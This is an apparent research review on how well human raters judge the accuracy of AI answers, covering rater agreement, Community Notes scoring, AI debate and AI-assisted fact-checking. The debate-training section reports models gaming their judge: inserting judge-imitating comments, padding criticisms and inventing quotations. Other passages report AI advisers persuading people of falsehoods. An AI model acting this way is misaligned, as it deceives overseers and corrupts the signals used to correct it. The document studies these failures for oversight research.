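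Specialists can agree closely on which answer is better but disagree on which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They almost always preferred the physicians' answers, and their agreement was high (alpha = 0.94). They agreed much less on whether an answer contained wrong information (alpha = 0.49). The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A developer who measured only their agreement on preferences would have overestimated how reliably they judged facts.

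Some physicians have agreed much better on accuracy. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of 0.85 among three experts. But the answers came from AI models of very different quality, with average scores ranging from 2.6 to 4.8, and raters agree more easily when differences are large. If 0.85 is the reliability of the three physicians' averaged ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of only 0.66 for a single physician.

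### Whether choosing different physicians would help

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) tested whether most disagreements came from a few careless or unusually strict physicians, whom a developer could replace. It used 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a large test of medical AI. Each judgment recorded whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

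Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the question was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing fuller questions, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the criteria also concerned what a good answer should do, not just whether its facts were right.

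Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell whether more physicians per case would help, because 94% of cases had only two raters and no physician rated the same case twice. If much of the disagreement is chance, averaging more ratings would remove it, but if physicians consistently interpret certain cases differently, a larger panel would measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

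### Settling disputes between raters

Developers can save money by paying for a third rater only when the first two disagree. At the disagreement rate in HealthBench, about 22 or 23 cases in every 100 would need a third rater, so each label would take an average of about 2.2 verdicts instead of 3. With true-or-false labels, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third rater cannot outvote two who agree. The labels can improve further if the third rater has more time, evidence or expertise than the first two.

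*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that adjudication makes expert answers more accurate. Physicians working alone answered 22 of 30 medical test questions correctly (73%). On another 60 questions, two physicians answered and an adjudicator settled any disagreement, and the final answer was correct 55 times (92%). The questions were different and the samples were small, so adjudication may not explain the whole gap.

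Huang and colleagues tested adjudication on the same hidden claims over several rounds. After checking the claims alone, the students saw an AI checker's verdict and reasons and decided whether to change their verdicts. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to about 80% after one round, and to 90.9% after two more with stronger AI checkers. In the first of these rounds, the students and the AI were both wrong on 11.2% of the claims, and the students corrected none of them.

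Those uncorrected claims show the main limit of this approach. If two raters independently accept 80% of persuasive wrong answers, both will accept 64% of them without a dispute. Even a perfect adjudicator would never see those answers unless the developer also sent a sample of undisputed labels.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, the volunteer system on X, tries to remove errors that raters share because of their politics. If most raters have the same politics, a simple average of their ratings will favour notes that suit their side. Community Notes instead favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another.

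Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version of the method, named after the system's former name. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

In the current system, "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program estimates the numbers on the right-hand side from the pattern of ratings, without any data on raters' politics, so people who tend to rate notes alike get similar viewpoint scores.

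Suppose the overall average and the raters' leniency add up to 0.4, and the raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates note A helpful, and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

- rating from people at +1: 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1
- rating from people at −1: 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0

Note A has an average rating of 0.9 but a helpfulness of only 0.1 if 90% of its raters are at +1. Note B, which both groups rate helpful, has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0.

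*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the main scoring model requires a note to have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, among other conditions. Note B would qualify if it had enough ratings. When a note has few ratings, the program deliberately underestimates its helpfulness, as if it had started with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. After adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, a note with ten ratings needs an average of about 0.76 to pass, while a note with 100 needs 0.44. This protects against flukes, but only 9% of notes ever appear under posts, on average about 26 hours after the post.

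### Whether helpful notes are accurate

The method can remove errors that divide raters by viewpoint, but it keeps errors that both sides make, so a false note that everyone finds convincing will get a high score. Volunteers rate notes for helpfulness, which includes clarity and tone as well as accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that many people may approve of a misleading note because it fits their beliefs.

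The published notes seem fairly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. However, volunteers writing about vaccines can cite a large body of research. To show that the scoring method selects accurate notes, researchers would also need to measure the accuracy of the notes it rejected.

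Some of the accuracy may come from professional fact-checkers. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check. The share is 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Good sources may therefore help a note get rated helpful, although few notes rely on fact-checkers directly.

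Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes were "informative" by measuring whether people who read them became less likely to agree with a post's claims. This is evidence that notes change readers' minds, but not that the notes are right, because a persuasive note that wrongly disputed a true claim would also pass the test.

Data from X suggest that the ratings help somewhat to distinguish good notes from bad ones. Wack and Warren looked at posts that had received a note calling them misleading. X displayed such a note on 27.5% of the posts that Grok had judged false and 15.5% of those it had judged true. Some notes in the second group corrected only a detail, and Grok makes mistakes, so 15.5% is not an error rate.

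People can also manipulate the ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing. Other research found that people could fake agreement by using accounts that appeared to have opposing viewpoints. This is less of a risk for a company that pays and assigns its own raters.

### Training on Community Notes ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models to write notes that would score well, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note and calculate a helpfulness score from those predictions. The language model would receive that score as its reward.

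This should reward a model less for flattering one political side than a simple average would. However, Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that models could learn to write polished but inaccurate notes that raters find helpful. They suggest AI tools that would help raters check notes, including systems that argue for and against a note.

Their proposal is a research plan, so it is not evidence that such training improves accuracy. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for a method that learns from how often researchers cite papers. That method does not use agreement between people with opposing views, so its results would not show whether the Community Notes approach works.

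### The cost of better labels

The table compares what each design removes, what it leaves, and what it costs.

| Design | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lay raters | Differences between individuals | Anything that fools most of them | About $0.90 per headline |
| Three fact-checkers | Individual differences, and errors that research exposes | Mistakes in sources they all use | Up to 90 minutes of work per article |
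| Specialists who review disputes with an AI checker | Errors that either side catches | Errors that both accept | About $13 per claim |
| Community Notes | Errors that follow political viewpoint | Errors that both sides make | Unpaid, but slow and limited to a few notes |

The lay figure comes from Allen and colleagues and covers ten ratings of 36 seconds each. The $13 is an estimate from the project by Huang and colleagues, which took over 400 hours for 944 claims at about $30 an hour. Those claims were much harder to check than a typical headline, which partly explains the difference in price.

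At these prices, specialists could not label a whole preference dataset. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons, each between two answers of ten claims, would contain 800,000 claims. Specialists would cost about $10 million if the claims were as hard to check as those in the research reports, while ten lay raters per claim would cost $720,000 in total.

A cheaper use of specialists is to measure the errors that lay raters share. For about $13,000, specialists could check 1,000 claims that lay raters had already labelled. But if only 4% of the claims were false, the sample would include about 40 false ones, too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Planting errors in correct claims is more efficient, because the person who alters a claim only has to confirm that the change made it false. With 100 planted errors, a developer could estimate the share that raters accept to within about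 10 percentage points. The planted errors would need to resemble the model's own mistakes, or the estimate could be badly wrong for the model's actual answers.

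## Raters who judge after an AI debate

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a rater who knows less than they do decides between them. Each system can win by exposing errors in the other's case, so it has a reason to point out errors the rater would have missed. Without debate, two raters might both accept a persuasive wrong answer, and an adjudicator would have no dispute to settle.

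### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. It has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements. If the judge cannot see the relevant document, they can reveal small parts of it.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
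4. The winner gains at the loser's expense, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

In the river example, a system defending the Loire would point out that the Loire is longer than the Seine. A rater who checked only the details in the Seine answer could miss this.

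In the original proposal, the systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hoped training would lead both to tell the truth. Most experiments instead assign one system the right answer and the other a wrong one. This lets researchers count how often the judge is right, but forces one system to argue for a false answer.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose one system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent challenges that one. After about 20 rounds of halving, only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that, with perfect play, a judge capable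 only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in board games of limited length. But few claims about history or medicine can be divided this neatly.

### Whether a lie is harder to defend than to expose

The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. It would be false if judges rejected a correct refutation because it conflicted with their beliefs or they couldn't follow it, or if a debater could invent evidence that nobody could check. And if neither system knew the truth, no one could expose the error.

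Claims that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are also hard to judge by debate. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points still support the claim. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

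Their own experiment avoided most of these problems. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed, and a third program judged from the six pixels they revealed. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can easily misreport a fact.

Arguing for the truth seems to give an AI adviser little advantage when it has no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Across four experiments, advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident in their own answers. People also failed to learn whom to trust unless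 they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, they went along 48% of the time with an adviser that had always been wrong, and 38% of the time with one that had always been right. The advisers had no opponent, so the results do not contradict Irving and colleagues, but they suggest that any benefit from debate has to come from the opponent.

### Reading questions with a hidden text

The early experiments with human judges used questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read a story of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, with quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could skim the story during that time. Workers who also saw the quotations did better than those who had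 only the story, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

The two arguments did not respond to each other, which may be why they didn't help. The same group therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success when they hid the story from the judge completely. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

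Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because a single source that may be wrong tries to win the rater's approval. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultants could quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so debate's advantage did not come from a larger quotation allowance. Debates were also about a third shorter.

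The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled consultant would be better at doing this. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as AI systems become more capable. However, they found no difference between the formats when they used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. They also introduced consultancy months after the debates began, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

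In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters on similar reading questions. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges' verdicts more accurate.

These results depend on the debaters having information that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), when no text was hidden from the judge, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested code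 and logic tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Factual claims fall between these cases. A rater could look up most facts but often doesn't have time, so in practice the debaters know more. Unlike questions about a story, however, factual claims can't be checked against a single text that contains all the evidence.

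### COVID-19 claims and firm beliefs

Judges in the reading experiments had no earlier beliefs about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. After surveying 650 Americans, the researchers recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

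Judges first marked a claim true or false. They then had three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, in which they could ask questions, and gave a second verdict. GPT-4o played all the AI roles. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after the 448 sessions of each type.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
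| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arises because consultancy made these judges less accurate. They abandoned a correct verdict in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point advantage of debate over consultancy was not statistically significant.

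Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged because consultants moved judges toward the right answer in some sessions and toward the wrong one in others. We can use the paper's session counts to separate these two effects and calculate J, the difference between the rates at which judges accepted right and wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
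| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 0.23 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.21 |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 0.26 |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

Judges who heard a consultant, a single AI defending one answer, were more likely to accept that answer whether it was true or false. Their verdicts were a slightly worse training signal than if they had heard no argument. Debate made judges more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a reward for truth requires.

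These figures assume an AI system that is wrong half the time. If a consultant were right 90% of the time and people responded to it the same way, 79% of their verdicts would be correct, which is more than after debate. But J would still be 0.21, so training on those verdicts would do little to discourage persuasive errors.

Debate also helped judges know how far to trust their verdicts. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Judges who had seen a debate did only slightly better than someone who always stated 50% confidence, who would score 0.25.

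The comparison has a weakness, because the two groups of judges differed. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more experience by then. Judges' accuracy was only about two points higher before the debates than before the consultancies, so the debate judges did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Random assignment would have controlled for this difference.

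Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which, like the human judges, were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, which the debaters knew. Only AI judges assessed a further set of claims about climate change, so the experiment does not show whether debate helps people assess such claims.

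### Unfamiliar claims and mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between a pair of more specific statements about the same subject, one true and one false. Next, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one exchange.

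| Judges | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People with mistaken beliefs improved most, although more than half of them still chose the false statement after the debate. Among all debate judges, about 21% switched from the false statement to the true one and 4% switched the other way. In consultancies, 20% switched to the true statement and 22.5% to the false one. The fear that people will dismiss any argument against their beliefs therefore looks exaggerated, at least for beliefs they do not hold strongly.

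The overall improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. Even if 57.6% is the true accuracy, J would be only 0.15. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

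Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% after debate. After debates, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident. A developer could keep only those confident verdicts, but would lose nearly three-quarters of the total.

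Combining verdicts seemed to help too. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. These verdicts were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not help.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheaper model would have to test that model first.

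### How debate differs from fact-checking

A debate judge has a much narrower job than a fact-checker. The table compares professional fact-checking with the two formats in which human judges did best relative to consultancy.

| | Professional fact-check | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the claim | The fact-checker | Researchers, from a reading test | Researchers, from a dataset of checked claims |
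| Who supplies the evidence | The fact-checker, from original sources and experts | Debaters, from one story | Debaters, from web sources that researchers collected |
| How the judge can verify a quotation | By reading the source | Software marks exact quotations | No direct way |
| Possible verdicts | True, false or something between | A probability for each of two answers | True or false, with a confidence rating |

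Quotations are the most important difference. Debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could cite accurate sources as well as misinformation, and judges could not open either. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to expand short extracts from search results into longer passages, so even a debater that quoted faithfully might have been quoting GPT-4o's wording. When debaters cite conflicting sources that the judge cannot read, the verdict still depends partly on plausibility, because the judge has to decide which of two cases sounds more believable rather than whether one answer does.

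A verified quotation can still mislead if its source is unreliable or if it leaves out important context. In the reading experiments, the story was correct by definition, and an opponent who had read it could supply the missing context. For a medical claim, the debaters may also have to argue over whether a study was sound, which a layperson may be unable to judge.

Unlike ordinary fact-checking, debate gives an opponent a reason to find the false claim in a long answer and direct the judge to it. This could help with errors near the end, where raters tend to skip text. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, nearly four times as long as the Japanese annotators spent when someone else had found the web pages for them. At that pace, debating every claim would be wasteful, but debating only the most doubtful claim in an answer might be practical. However, an opponent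 may also attack true claims that sound doubtful.

Debate handles half-true claims poorly because one side has to win. In Carro and colleagues' materials, the "true" statement about supersonic aircraft is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending it explained that the ban applied to flights over American territory, which is narrower than the statement suggests. A fact-checker might rate the statement "Mostly True" and add the missing detail, but a debate judge can only accept or reject it. If the judge accepts it, a reward based on that verdict would treat the overstatement as fully accurate.

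Asking for a probability, as Michael and colleagues did, does not solve this. A judge might answer 50% because half of the claim is wrong, or because the debate left them with no idea. The original proposal is more flexible, since both debaters could defend "partly true" and a judge could reward a debater for showing that the evidence is insufficient. Irving and colleagues warn that judges must not reward this too easily, or debaters will learn to argue that nothing can be known.

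### Debate verdicts as a training reward

Few experiments have trained models on debate verdicts, and none of those described here used people's verdicts on factual claims. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. But the debaters had to defend wrong answers half the time, so the training taught them to argue well rather than to answer truthfully.

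Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the original aim. They trained one model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a critic, which argued that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

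When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising even after its accuracy began to fall. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the solver stopped improving at some point but largely kept its accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

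The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Even with the limit, the critic sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem instead of finding a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved the solver's accuracy, but that its critic learned to win with false criticisms.

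A weaker judge made the critic's tactics worse. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although both sides still used capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict for both right and wrong solutions. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, so knowing the correct verdict was not enough to convince the judge.

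Debates about facts would probably be harder to judge. A maths judge can examine the whole problem and solution and try to work out the answer, so it has some chance of catching an invented quotation, whereas a rater who hears an invented quotation from a medical journal has to find the article. Software could compare quotations with their sources, as it did for Michael and colleagues, but the rater would still need a way to check whether the source was right.

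## Raters assisted by search and AI fact-checkers

A rater who doubts a source can search the web, read evidence that someone else has collected, or ask an AI system to check the claim. These tools save time but leave less of the judgment to the rater. A rater who searches still has to find and weigh the evidence, but one who gets an AI verdict only has to decide whether to accept it. A developer can also skip the rater and train a model directly on the AI system's verdicts.

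### Evidence that improved crowd ratings

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), American crowd workers rated how misleading 368 news articles were, from 1 to 7. One group only read each article. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. A third group did not search but read up to four of the second group's links, including those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each group supplied up to 54 ratings per article, 18 from each political leaning.

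Four journalists rated the same articles, and the correlation between any two journalists' ratings averaged 0.65. In the table, a panel of workers matches the journalists if its average rating predicts a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist's ratings do.

| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
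| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Individual workers benefited about equally from searching for themselves and from reading links supplied to them. Larger panels were more accurate when everyone searched separately, probably because workers who read the same links made some of the same errors. Workers with shared links agreed with each other most, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the less accurate method for a large panel.

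The search group may also have contained more careful people. Its instructions were harder, so the researchers had to start with 2,185 people to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the group that did no research. The journalists had to search for evidence too, which may have brought their ratings closer to the search group's.

### Searches that made false news more believable

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that searching online made people more likely to believe false news (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). In five experiments, Americans judged popular articles that a panel of professional fact-checkers also rated. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who searched with people who did not. In the other three, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again.

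The table shows how searching changed the percentage of articles that people rated true. The last column gives the change in J, the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false articles.

| Study | Time since publication | False articles | True articles | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
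| 4, on COVID-19 | Within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. J fell when people searched after giving a first verdict and rose slightly when they searched before giving one. Raters of AI answers would normally search first, as people did in studies 1 and 5, so those studies are the closer comparison. However, the changes in J are small, and the increases in belief in true articles in studies 2 and 4 were not statistically significant.

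In study 5, a browser extension recorded the search results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw many unreliable links but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues did not control which results people saw, so the links may not have caused the rise.

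Search terms seem to explain part of it. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase reliable outlets would be unlikely to use. None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. People who pasted in an article's headline or web address were also much more likely to get unreliable results.

### Why the two sets of results differ

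Part of the conflict comes from how each team measured success. Resnick and colleagues used correlations, which would not change if searching made every article look slightly more truthful. Aslett and colleagues counted how often people accepted false articles. Resnick's team also got its best results by averaging many people's judgments, while Aslett's team measured individuals.

The tasks differed too. Workers in the 2021 experiment had to pass a quiz on the instructions and submit a link with each rating, while most participants in the later experiments were only encouraged to search. But study 5 enforced searching more strictly and still found a large increase in belief in false articles, so lack of effort is not the whole explanation.

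Timing is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because study 3 used the same articles as study 2, three to six months later, and the effect on belief in false news was almost as large. A delay should help because fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, and people who search soon after publication may find little except copies of the false story. The crowd workers in the 2021 experiment rated many of their articles weeks or months after publication.

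Source quality probably matters more. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, after which their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Reliable information about the pandemic was widely available. However, study 4 also concerned COVID-19 and found the opposite effect, so a well-covered subject does not guarantee a useful search.

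Developers can reduce the risk by giving raters evidence from vetted sources, but this leads to more shared errors. Resnick and colleagues suggest a compromise in which raters search for themselves and also read links found by other people, especially people with different politics. Telling raters to search for the underlying fact instead of pasting in the model's sentence would also help.

### People misled by AI explanations

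An AI explanation saves the rater from reading the sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. They were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% with a short explanation from ChatGPT instead. Reading the explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages.

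Although the averages were similar, the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. When ChatGPT's explanation gave the wrong verdict, only 35% of the workers' answers were right, compared with 49% on the same claims without help and 54% with the passages. Some workers said the quotations in the explanations convinced them, even when the quotations or reasoning were wrong. ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would have been more accurate if they had copied its verdicts.

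Si and colleagues also tried showing people one explanation for each side, much like a one-round debate. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they were no more accurate overall than with the passages alone. Combining the passages with a single explanation did not improve accuracy over the passages alone either.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, rejected four and was unsure about 13. Seeing these checks did not improve people's discernment (J), their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant, whereas fact-checks written by people raised it by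 18 points.

Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it gave an uncertain answer. An AI assistant that answers "I'm not sure" may therefore not make raters more cautious.

Both experiments used versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date. Newer checkers can help. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by AI systems made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier research. When people knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their politics.

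Better models can still mislead people if they argue for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI system instructed to argue either for or against it. The systems shifted average belief substantially in both directions. People rated the systems that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative, so a developer who used those ratings as preference labels would reward a model for promoting conspiracy theories. A later correction reversed the effect on belief.

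### Combining human and AI judgments

The most detailed test on real AI answers is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, with labels from higher-quality human raters as the reference standard. Its AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the checker's confidence.

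Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and the AI checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts on those sentences and AI verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdicts, the same combination reached 91.3%.

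On the uncertain sentences, showing raters the search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the checker was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor misled them.

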